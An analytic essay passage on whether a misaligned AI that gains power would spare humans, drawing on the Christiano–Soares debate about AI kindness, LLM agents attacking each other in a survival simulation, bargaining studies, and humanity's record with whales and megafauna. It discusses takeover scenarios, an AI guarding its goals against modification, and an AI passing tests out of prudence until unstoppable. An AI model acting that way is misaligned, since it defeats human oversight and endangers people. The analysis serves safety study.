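Humans don't fully share a fate with each other either, since people can leave one society and raise children in another. But Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* that human cooperation resembles cooperation within a multicellular body in its division of labour, its communication and the way people's reproductive success depends on others. Slavery and war show how much conflict can remain despite these similarities.

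Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, extends the comparison to machines. He starts with the theory that cells become cancerous when they lose contact with the signals that coordinate the body. He argues that non-living systems can fail similarly if the higher levels don't leave enough control to the parts. A cell can pursue goals of its own, while a graphics chip removed from a computer does nothing. An AI agent that can act independently is more like the cell. For systems that combine people and AI, Bennett proposes that humans set constraints on the parts so that the whole behaves as they want. This resembles policing more than common reproduction, and it protects people only while they can enforce the constraints.

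An AI economy's early need for human workers is like a lion's need for zebras. Once robots took over the work, the AI could still make copies of itself without them. Boudry and Friederich noted that developers now decide which AI systems get a successor. This makes AI's reproduction depend on humans, but an AI that could copy itself onto other machines would no longer need their approval. Natural selection also acted on countless bodies and could eliminate those that ran themselves down, whereas there may be only one AI economy.

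Ties formed by shared reproduction are much harder to break. A dialysis machine can end a patient's dependence on his kidneys, but his children still inherit the genes that his kidney cells carry. These ties can still break, since some parasites have lost their mitochondria, and several lineages have lost the plastids that once let them live on sunlight. But most complex cells have kept their mitochondria for more than a billion years, while American farmers gave up most of their working horses within a few decades.

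## The view that the strong may care about the weak

Usefulness, law and shared fate give the strong selfish reasons to hold back, but each can fail as the gap in power widens. The remaining restraint is the term wL, the care of the strong for what the weak would lose. People disagree about how much care is enough, whether an AI would have any, and whether it would be the right kind.

### A very small amount of kindness

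The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended this view in an online exchange with Nate Soares in 2023. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were nearly certain that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms, and Christiano objected to that certainty. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, with rapid industrialisation and conflict as likely causes.

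In Christiano's narrow sense of the word, an agent is kind to the extent that it would use its own resources to help whatever weak agents exist get what they want. This is different from liking a certain form of life. Someone who loves the look of cows might prefer a field of perfect artificial cows to the real herd. But a kind person tries to work out what the cows in the herd want, and avoids doing anything to them that they would find perverse if they understood it.

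Kindness here means the fraction of its resources an agent would spend on protecting the preferences of weak agents. Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of theirs, though cows get only a small part of that. Humans kill cows, but for meat, not for a trivial gain. He is interested in this low level of kindness, at which an agent would make a small effort for the weak but not a large sacrifice.

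Let T be everything the agent controls and k its kindness. The most it will give up for the weak is kT, which takes the place of wL in the restraint inequality. It spares them if

$$kT > R + D - C - V - P$$

R is limited by what the weak have, but T can keep growing. Kindness is therefore unusual among the restraints, because the same k protects the weak more as the agent gains resources. Suppose k is one billionth. While the AI controls only the Earth, it will give up almost nothing for humans. If it later controls all the Sun's light, about 2.2 billion times what reaches the Earth, it will give up as much as 2.2 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If k were one trillionth, it would give up only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Christiano thinks that humans needn't die if k is a billionth, but he accepts that at a trillionth an AI might only store a record of their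 brains.

The early period is therefore the most dangerous, because the AI then has the least to spare and the Earth makes up most of its resources.

### Why an AI might have any

Christiano's main evidence is that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they are kind to at least one part in a million. Anyone confident that an AI's kindness will be below one part in a trillion is therefore confident that it will be a million times less kind than humans.

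Humans are only one example, but Christiano argues that they are a fair one, because any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it. By contrast, people who predicted that AI would enjoy art because humans do would be picking out a trait because they happen to have it.

He also points out that human preferences are many and messy. The more wants an agent has, the more likely at least one is kind. If each want independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, an agent with 100 wants has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of having at least one kind want, and an agent with 1,000 wants has about a 63% chance. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to argue that an AI with a hundred wants will probably have one that can always use more energy. Both could be right about the same AI, which would then take nearly everything and leave a little.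 But if a single training process shapes all the wants, they aren't independent, and neither calculation holds.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, for example, and they understood each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. He concludes that aliens might not be kind and that AIs almost certainly won't be. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness look more common. If ten features can each produce some kindness, and each independently has an even chance of appearing in another sort of mind, only one mind in 1,024 will have none of them. To avoid this conclusion, Yudkowsky has to say that AIs lack all ten for a common reason, such as never having evolved.

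AIs might also become kind because developers train them to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for behaving well towards users. This training may only make them appear kind, but Christiano thinks the pressures on early humans were no better suited to producing real kindness.

Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Humans became kind before they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He agrees that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its training includes enough cases where kindness is a serious disadvantage. A customer-service AI may rarely meet such cases, but an AI trained to win wars would meet them constantly.

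### Help that nobody asked for

Soares replied that caring about the preferences of the weak can mean many things, and that most of them would not leave humans alive and well. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive what they had wished for. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, which would change those preferences. An AI could understand these problems perfectly and still care about preferences in a way that ruins people.

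Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship, which he values more. He guesses that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its wishes. On this view, needing only a tiny share doesn't protect the weak, because the agent may prefer to use that share for something similar that it likes better. The agent in the Bit Universe, for example, cared about the human region but rewrote it to its own taste.

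Christiano answered that people who want to help others usually ask them, and try something else if the others hate the proposed help. A helper who asked would soon learn that humans don't want to die, without having to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares was more worried about a series of steps that people accept one at a time, but that ends somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But after the exchange, he thought it a little more likely that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

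Another participant asked why a helper who was afraid of doing harm wouldn't leave the aliens alone. This seems a good answer as far as survival goes. An AI needs to understand people deeply to give them good lives, but it can leave them alone if it knows little more than that they need air, food and sunlight. So Soares's objection counts more against the hope that an AI would look after humans well than against the hope that it would let them live.

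### A better version of the weak

A caring agent might also replace the weak with something it cares about more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where the exchange took place, expects that an AI's kindness could change beyond recognition as the AI reflects on it. He compares this to the decline of belief in gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people neglect these spirits because they no longer think they are real, not because they have become callous. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "preferences" or "weak agents" are confused ideas. It might then direct its kindness towards some ideal version of a human, which for an AI trained on text could be a mind far better than people at producing text.

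Habryka thinks he might conclude, after enough thought, that beings alive now deserve no special consideration over those who could exist instead. An agent that reached this conclusion might still care a great deal, but L, the loss to those already alive, would no longer matter to it.

Christiano replied that this is a prediction about what humans would come to want, and he doesn't believe it. He doubts that people would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing beings if they had more time to think. He says utilitarians typically treat existing and merely possible beings alike, but few other people do. Most parents, for instance, would refuse to exchange their child for a cleverer and happier one.

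Another participant argued that an agent won't go through a process of reflection if it foresees that the result would horrify it. This fits well with the bleak view, on which an AI will guard its goals against modification. An AI that began with a little kindness would then guard that too. Habryka's objection holds only if the AI doesn't notice the change or regards it as correcting a mistake, as people do when they stop believing in spirits.

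### Respect for agents with other values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of care that gives the strong less reason to replace the weak. His essay, part of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, begins by comparing a paperclip-making AI with a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible. Human bodies produce happiness inefficiently, so a utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to dismantle existing people, as the AI would, and replace them with whatever feels the most pleasure per unit of energy.

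Carlsmith thinks being nice means giving others' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even for someone who could get away with it and sees no point in what they do with their lives. Other reasons can outweigh this one. He rejects the extreme version in which an agent wants only to satisfy everybody's preferences, partly because such an agent would have to satisfy sadists.

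A large part of this niceness is respect for boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a group of honest, law-abiding people who mainly want to make paperclips, which they store in their own garages. Their neighbours have no more right to stop them than to stop a stamp collector. If the group grew rich through fair trade and became the most powerful on Earth, most of the future's resources would go into paperclips, but everyone else would keep a large and secure share. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste of the galaxies, yet very different from a future in which the paperclip makers kill everyone and take their property. An AI could therefore spare humans even if its goals seemed worthless to them.

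Respecting a boundary is different from having a large w. A farmer who only weighs the bees' loss against his gain may plough the meadow once crop prices rise, while one who regards the meadow as the bees' property doesn't make that comparison. Boundaries are therefore a stronger protection, but only for those whom the strong recognise as owners. American courts respected boundaries between settlers while allowing the government to take Native land. Carlsmith accepts that drawing the lines is hard, and asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

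Carlsmith also leaves open whether AIs will be nice. He discusses Yudkowsky, who agrees that a nice person who woke up among weaker aliens wouldn't slaughter them, but thinks this trait is specific to humans, or perhaps to evolved creatures in general. Carlsmith explains what kind of care would protect the weak, but gives little reason to expect it in an AI. His practical advice is that humans should show the same tolerance to peaceful AIs that want different things.

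### The North Sentinelese

The North Sentinelese live on an island of about 60 square kilometres in India's Andaman archipelago. Most estimates of their number fall between 50 and 200. They hunt and fish with bows and spears, sell nothing, and have no allies. India has more than a billion people and a modern navy, and could take the island in a day.

Instead, India forbids outsiders to land there, under a 1956 regulation that protects the islands' tribes, and it patrols the surrounding waters. Anthropologists and officials began visiting with coconuts and other gifts in 1967, but the government ended these visits in the 1990s. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary. India prosecuted no islanders for the killings and gave up trying to recover Chau's body. The police did arrest the fishermen who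 had taken him to the island.

Trade can't explain this, because V is zero. The islanders' arrows deter fishermen and missionaries, but they wouldn't stop an army. Neglect alone can't explain it either, because the patrols take money and effort. The government must therefore be giving some weight to what the islanders would lose.

The North Sentinelese were not always treated this way. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, seized an elderly couple and four children and took them to Port Blair, the colonial capital of the islands. The couple fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents. After the British settled the neighbouring islands, disease and violence helped reduce the Great Andamanese from several thousand in the 1850s to about fifty today. The North Sentinelese were as helpless against the British as they are against India, so the gap in power can't explain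 the difference in treatment. Indian officials now know what happened to the neighbours, and they fear that an ordinary infection could kill most of the islanders.

Some anthropologists, officials and campaigners care a good deal, and the law turns their concern into a penalty for everyone else, so the policy doesn't require every Indian to care. A fisherman who wants to poach near the island stays away because of P, which exists because of somebody else's w.

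The island is also easy to give up. Reefs surround it, it has no natural harbour, and India has hundreds of other islands. The Indian government has protected other groups less well where the land is worth more. It built a main road through the reserve of the Jarawa, who live on larger islands nearby. In 2002 the Supreme Court ordered the stretches inside the reserve to be closed, but the local administration kept them open. In 2022 the government approved a container port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, where a few hundred Shompen live mostly in the forest. The government says the project won't harm the Shompen, but critics fear that it will expose them to disease and destroy their forest.

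India therefore seems to be about as kind as Christiano describes, willing to make a small effort but not a large sacrifice. The North Sentinelese have kept their island because they needed only a small effort from India.

### AI agents short of energy

Researchers have put AI agents into simple games where the agents can harm or exploit each other, though nobody can observe how an AI treats a population at its mercy.

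Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. In their version, a language model controls each agent on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving takes 2 units of energy, staying still takes 1, and reproducing takes 150. An agent that finds food gains 50. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal, not even survival, but told them that an agent dies when its energy runs out and that it can kill others to get theirs.

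In the larger simulations, food grew back and up to 60 agents could live at once. Agents run by OpenAI's GPT-4o often shared energy and occasionally attacked. Those run by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also shared and attacked, while those run by GPT-4.1-mini shared little and didn't attack.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. They ran these trials with the standard instructions and again with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

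| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per wording. A model that attacks 30% of the time would show no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one could also be due to chance. If the added sentence had no effect and six of the twelve trials ended in an attack, a split at least this uneven would happen 8% of the time.

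Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Their results don't support this well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials, and both are more capable than GPT-4o.

An agent can spare its neighbour without caring about it. In another test, the agents had to cross a deadly patch of poison to fetch treasure. GPT-4.1 crossed every time, so it may have spared its neighbour because it put little value on its own survival. It also shared no energy with the neighbour. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better candidate for care, because it refused to cross in two-thirds of the trials but shared its energy in five-sixths of the starvation trials.

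### Bargaining with a weaker side

Bargaining experiments test whether AI agents take more when they are stronger. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models each negotiated the price of a house against a copy of itself. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled halfway, at $230,000.

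In some versions, one side had a stronger position. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and was in no hurry, while a weak seller had to sell during a recession. A strong buyer had other houses to choose from, and a weak buyer had a growing family and no alternative. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the models also received details of the house and the neighbourhood.

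| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but none of the four models produced that result. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $8,700 more than the confident one. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models mostly ignored their leverage, and that better models didn't negotiate better. GPT-4.1-nano's buyers paid the highest price they could afford whether they were weak or strong, so the models seem to have missed their advantage rather than held back out of mercy.

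*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes a larger study with a different result. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which a seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

Between models from the same company, the stronger one got more of the profit. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the joint profit. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3%. Liang and Xu also mention a trial in which Anthropic let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings, and the more capable agents got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. Between models from different companies, capability alone didn't determine the split. Qwen3-Max was among the most capable of the nine models, but as a seller it kept only 27.3% against the best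 models of the other two companies.

An agent's position mattered more than its capability. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with delay. If the buyer's profit kept only 40% of its value each round and the seller's kept 90%, the buyer was under much more pressure to settle. Bargaining theory predicts that such a buyer gets about 13% of the profit, but the models acting as buyers got 40%. When the seller was under more pressure, the buyer's predicted share was 91%, but the buyers got 71%.

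The better-placed side took more, but left the other side much more than theory predicts. This could be because the agents learned a concern for fairness from human writing, or because they didn't see how large the advantage was. Their statements don't show which explanation is right, because some agents appealed to fairness while reasoning privately about their own profit.

In both studies, the weaker side can refuse the deal and leave the stronger with nothing. The stronger side therefore has a selfish reason to offer something, so its offer doesn't measure w. Economists isolate care in people with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. The starvation trials are closer to this game, since an agent that strikes first faces no punishment. But the two agents start equally strong, so even these trials don't show how a model treats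 someone much weaker.

The models are also old. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced every model in the two 2025 studies with a more capable one, and even the best models in the 2026 study came out in the second half of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the starvation trials with models released in 2026.

### An agent that someone can still switch off

Testing newer models would still not show why an AI shares its energy, which is the main difficulty. It may care about the other agent, but it may also have learned that developers reward sharing, or be playing the part that the instructions suggest. Its developers can retrain it or switch it off, and nothing it takes in a game is useful to it outside the game. If one added sentence did stop most of GPT-4o's attacks, then w depended at least as much on the wording as on the model.

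Suppose an AI is equally likely to be caring or merely prudent. A caring AI spares the weak in 95% of tests, and a prudent one does so in 90%, because it expects trouble otherwise. After it has spared the weak once, the chance that it is caring is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 0.51$$

so the test has hardly changed anything. If it attacks instead, the chance that it is caring falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or one third. Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, because a prudent AI and a caring one both have a reason to behave well.

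More tests of the same kind help only slowly, and they don't help at all if an AI that behaves well only out of prudence learns to pass every time. Such an AI would no longer need to behave well once nobody could stop it. India's treatment of the North Sentinelese is better evidence of care than any of these experiments, because India knows it could take the island at any time.

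## What humans have done to other species

For tens of thousands of years, humans have had no reason to fear punishment for what they do to other species. A hunter who killed the last mammoth in a valley would have faced no penalty. Because expected punishment (P) was close to zero, the record shows how well the other restraints worked without it. A test of an AI may not show this, since the AI may behave well only because it expects to be punished otherwise.

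### The largest land animals

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived in the late ice age. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, two wild relatives of cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. The other 46 included giant ground sloths, giant armadillos and many relatives of the elephant. Many of the big predators, such as the sabre-toothed cats, also died out.

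Researchers have argued about the cause for two centuries, because many of these animals disappeared around the time the last ice age ended. Svenning and colleagues think that humans were the main cause and that climate had little effect. They point out that plants, insects and small animals survived almost unharmed, although a hostile climate should have hurt them too. Large mammals had also lived through earlier swings between cold and warm periods, and no comparable loss had occurred for at least 30 million years. The losses also came at very different times across regions. They were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia, heavier in the Americas, and almost total in Australia. They were generally lighter where the animals had lived longer alongside humans and their ancestors.

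Genetic evidence gives a check that doesn't depend on dating fossils. A living animal's DNA contains traces of how large its species' population was at different times. Populations should rise and fall with the ice ages if climate drove the changes, or fall as people spread out of Africa if humans did. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, a 2023 study of living species of large mammals, found the second pattern. This is good support, though several of the same researchers worked on both studies.

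Others still consider the question open. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. *Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals* (2026) puts North America's losses at about 38 genera and describes the causes as "fiercely debated". Both papers report the dispute but add little to the case for climate, since the first is a study of tooth marks and the second presents a method for identifying bones. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a 2026 review, suggests that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. Climate may therefore have weakened some populations that hunters then killed off, but the whole pattern of extinctions is hard to explain without humans.

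The hunters needn't have intended any of this, or even noticed it. Large animals breed slowly, so a few extra deaths a year are enough. Suppose hunting makes a population of 100,000 shrink by 1% a year. About 74,000 animals are left after 30 years, a decline that a hunter might blame on bad winters, and 88 are left after 700 years.

### The weight of the world's mammals

Counting extinct species misses most of the decline, because a species can lose nearly all its members and still exist. Biologists also estimate biomass, the combined weight of a group's living members. The figures below are in millions of tonnes. The 1850 values and the wild totals come from work by Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and others at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The present weights of humans and domestic mammals come from their 2023 census, *The global biomass of wild mammals*.

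| | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| Humans and domestic mammals | 200 | 1,020 |

Wild mammals made up about half the weight of all mammals in 1850 and make up about 5% today, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) puts the fall in wild mammals since 1850 at about 70%, and notes that African elephants alone weighed roughly as much then as all wild land mammals do now. Nature Asia's journal announcement, *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025), says only that wild mammals have more than halved, and warns that figures for the nineteenth century need caution.

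The present-day figures are uncertain too. Researchers multiply the number of animals by their average weight, but global counts exist for only about 6% of land mammal species, so they estimate the rest with a statistical model. Santini and colleagues instead used how densely animals live in places where people have counted them, and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) answers that about 85% of this weight comes from ten species, and that the method gives far more animals than specialists think exist. Even if Santini's figure is right, wild mammals make up less than a tenth of the total.

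The decline on land began long before 1850. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the total mass of wild land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million by 10,000 years ago. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the usual estimate for the distant past is very uncertain and may be too low, in which case humans have removed even more.

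The total weight of mammals is far greater today than ever before, because people used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to feed themselves and their animals. Cattle make up 38% of it, and farmed pigs weigh as much as all whales, seals and dolphins combined.

### Plant growth, extinctions and hunting

Nearly all land animals live, directly or indirectly, on plant growth. The Journalist's Resource explains how ecologists measure the human share of it. They work out how much people use of the energy that plants store each year by photosynthesis, and how much growth is lost because people replaced a forest with something less productive, such as a car park. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues found in 2013 that the human share had risen from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The world's population roughly quadrupled in that time, so the share per person fell by about half. This was mainly because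 farmers got more from each field.

People take that quarter very unevenly. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) mapped the human share for every year since 1600, in squares half a degree wide, along with a measure of ecological disruption. It found critical losses on more than half of the world's land.

Recorded extinctions are much rarer than declines. *Circling the drain* (2022) gives slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species lost in 520 years, counting those that survive only in captivity. That is about 1% of the 70,000 or so that biologists have described. Biologists often assume that without humans about two species in 10,000 would die out per century. At that rate, about 73 vertebrate species would have disappeared over the same 520 years, so the recorded rate is nearly ten times the assumed natural rate. If the natural rate is a twentieth of that, as some biologists think, the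 ratio is nearly 200. The true number of losses is higher than the recorded one, because nobody was monitoring most species.

Extinctions may not be speeding up. Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) studied 912 recorded extinctions of plants and animals over five centuries and found that the rate peaked about a hundred years ago in several groups. Many of the extinct species lived on islands, where rats, cats and other animals introduced by people did much of the killing. The species now in danger live mostly on continents and are losing their habitat, so the past rate may be a poor guide to the next century.

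Humans also hunt differently from other predators. Chris Darimont and colleagues (2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that hunters, fishers and wild predators kill each year. At the median, people killed adult fish at about 14 times the rate of other marine predators, and large carnivores at about nine times the rate at which carnivores kill each other. They killed plant-eating land animals at about the same rate as wild predators. Most predators take the young and the weak, while people with nets and rifles can take healthy adults that would have bred for years. The comparison covers only populations that someone has studied, usually because people exploit them, so it may exaggerate the difference.

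### Which kind of taking did most

By weight, direct consumption probably did the most damage to wild mammals. Land mammals lost about 30 million tonnes before farming began, and another 70 million since. Marine mammals have lost about 90 million since 1850, nearly all to whalers. If hunting caused the early losses on land and farming caused all the later ones, hunting accounts for 120 of the 190 million tonnes, or 63%. If climate caused all the early losses, hunting's share is still 47%. The real share is likely higher than that, because hunters also shot much of what disappeared later, including most of the American bison.

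Displacement harms most other species more than being eaten does. Rare beetles and orchids, for example, disappear when farmers clear the forest, even though nobody eats them. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes the current decline in biodiversity mainly to changes in land use. But people still eat wild animals. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026) estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half the estimated mass of mammals in its forests in 2000.

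Both kinds of loss often happen in the same place. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) compared the mammals at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that models predict once lived there. The models predicted an average of 390 kg of medium and large mammals per site, but the actual average was only 90 kg. The biggest species had lost the most, and the sites with the most animals left were in protected areas.

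Extraction, by contrast, has increased the numbers of some species. People keep cattle, pigs and chickens for meat, milk and eggs, and these are now among the most numerous large animals in history. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, yet the populations grow. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, had no such use and died out in Poland in 1627.

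Extraction from one species is also a leading cause of the displacement of others. Livestock occupy over a quarter of the world's land surface, which wild animals can seldom share. A hectare that supports a cow is worth more to a farmer than one that supports deer, so the farmer's gain from removing the deer (R) includes the cow's value (V).

### How people stopped killing whales

In the 1840s American whalers hunted mostly right whales and sperm whales, largely for lamp oil. Most of the killing came after kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1850s, although people often credit petroleum with saving the whales. Blue and fin whales had been safe because they could outswim a rowing boat. Around 1870 the Norwegian Svend Foyn perfected a cannon that fired exploding harpoons from a steamship, which sharply reduced C. In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to harden liquid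 oils with hydrogen. Manufacturers could then make margarine and soap from whale oil, and R rose again. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern allowed crews to cut up whales far from any coast.

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. In the Antarctic, the number of blue whales fell from about 239,000 to perhaps 360 by the early 1970s. According to Daily Maverick (2025), four kinds of great whale once made up 80% of the weight of all marine mammals.

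The industry was destroying its own supply, even though V is supposed to protect useful species. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that this can be profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company owns 10,000 whales, that their number grows by 5% a year, and that each whale killed brings a profit of $10,000. The company can kill 500 a year forever and earn $5 million a year. Or it can kill them all, earn $100 million, and invest the money at 10%, which gives $10 million a year. Keeping the whales is more profitable only if their number grows faster than the invested money would. Whales breed too slowly for that at many ordinary interest rates.

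In reality nobody owned the whales, which made things worse. A captain who spared a whale left it for the next ship, so its future calves were worth almost nothing to him, like Olson's roving bandit. Being hard to find did not fully protect the last few blue whales, because ships that went south for fin whales could still shoot any blue whale they met.

The International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 treaty, limited the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales or six sei whales. This gave crews no reason to spare the rarer species. The limits were also too high, and the Soviet Union killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them.

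By the 1960s vegetable oils had replaced whale oil for most uses, and too few large whales were left to make big fleets profitable. Britain and the Netherlands sold their factory ships. R had fallen for most countries, though Japan still wanted the meat. Public feeling changed at about the same time. A record of humpback songs released in 1970 sold widely, and campaigners made the whale a symbol of the environmental movement. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Many of the countries that voted for it had no whaling industry to lose. The United States supplied some of the penalty by threatening to bar countries that ignored the commission from American fishing grounds.

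w and P rose, but mostly after R had fallen and the whales were nearly gone. The moratorium was still useful, because a few countries would have kept whaling without it. Norway and Iceland later resumed commercial whaling, as did Japan after leaving the International Whaling Commission in 2019, but all three catch far fewer whales than the old fleets did.

Whales have recovered unevenly from hunting. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell from about 27,000 to 450 and have returned to about 25,000. Gray whales off the west coast of North America recovered to about 27,000 in 2016, but then lost roughly half their number in a decade, apparently because they were short of food. Antarctic blue whales were still at about 1% of their original number in the late 1990s. Hunting North Atlantic right whales has been banned since the 1930s, yet fewer than 400 exist, because ships hit them and fishing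 ropes entangle them. Displacement by other human activity can therefore keep a population small long after hunting ends. The total mass of marine mammals is still about 30% of what it was in 1850.

### Cattle in India

India has nearly 200 million cattle, and most of its states ban or restrict the slaughter of cows, as the 1950 constitution directs. Hindus revere the cow, and most don't eat beef. This restraint is unusual because it appeared many centuries ago, when cattle were in no danger of dying out.

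How far it depends on w is less clear. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in 1966 that Indian farmers needed their cattle too much to eat them. Oxen pulled the ploughs, and dung was used as fuel and fertiliser. A family with little land could let a cow wander and feed at other people's expense. On this account, V explains the custom, because the religious rule stopped hungry families from killing the animal for food in a drought when they would need it once the rains came.

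Tractors have since reduced the need for male cattle as draft animals, which partly tests whether cattle numbers depend on usefulness. The number of cows in India's livestock census rose by 18% between 2012 and 2019, to about 145 million, but the number of male cattle fell by 30%, from about 68 million to 47 million. Farmers who can't slaughter male calves can still abandon them, sell them illegally, or avoid breeding them. The 2019 census counted about five million strays. Reverence and law seem to save many cattle from slaughter, but the number of cattle seems to depend on how useful they are, much as the number of horses did in America.

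Water buffaloes are close relatives of cows and produce a large share of India's milk, but they don't receive the same protection. Most states allow their slaughter, and India is one of the world's biggest exporters of their meat.

### What people pay to protect wildlife

A 2020 report led by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019. That was roughly 0.15% of the world's income that year, which was about $87 trillion. The report put subsidies that harm nature, mostly for farming, fishing and forestry, at $274 billion to $542 billion, which is about twice the spending on protection, or more.

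Some of this spending is self-interested, as when a city protects a forest to keep its drinking water clean. But even if only a tenth of it comes from kindness, people spend about 150 times the one part in a million that Christiano had in mind. This is not enough to stop the decline, because animals live on land that people also want. A small w saves a population only when R is also small.

Wolves and bison recovered in Europe when R fell and w rose together. Since the early 1960s, according to Svenning and colleagues, the number of wolves there has grown by more than 1,800% and the number of European bison by more than 16,000%. They credit greater public tolerance. Farmers had also abandoned much poor land, which left more room for the animals. The percentages are this large only because so few animals remained at the start. Hunters had killed the last wild European bison in the 1920s, and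 every one alive today descends from a dozen captive animals.

### Whether humans are a guide to AI

One hopeful argument is based on the many species humans have not destroyed. When one species is stronger than another, often the two help each other (as humans and honeybees do), they avoid each other (as swimmers and jellyfish do), or the stronger ignores the weaker (as humans ignore most plankton). On this argument, a misaligned AI will probably treat humans in one of these ways too. Greater power makes it easier to destroy a rival but also easier to avoid or cooperate with it, so power alone is not a reason to expect the worst.

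The recorded extinctions fit this view, since 99% of known vertebrate species still exist. But plankton and most deep-sea fish have nothing that humans can easily reach and use. Humans would be in a different position if an AI had a use for land, energy or metal. Large animals that were worth eating and lived where people wanted to live did much worse. Whales also show that a species left alone may not stay that way. In 1850 humans left blue whales alone because nobody could catch them. Power then made them cheaper to kill and new technology made their oil more valuable, so C and R both changed to the whales' disadvantage. The hopeful argument accounts for the first change but not the second.

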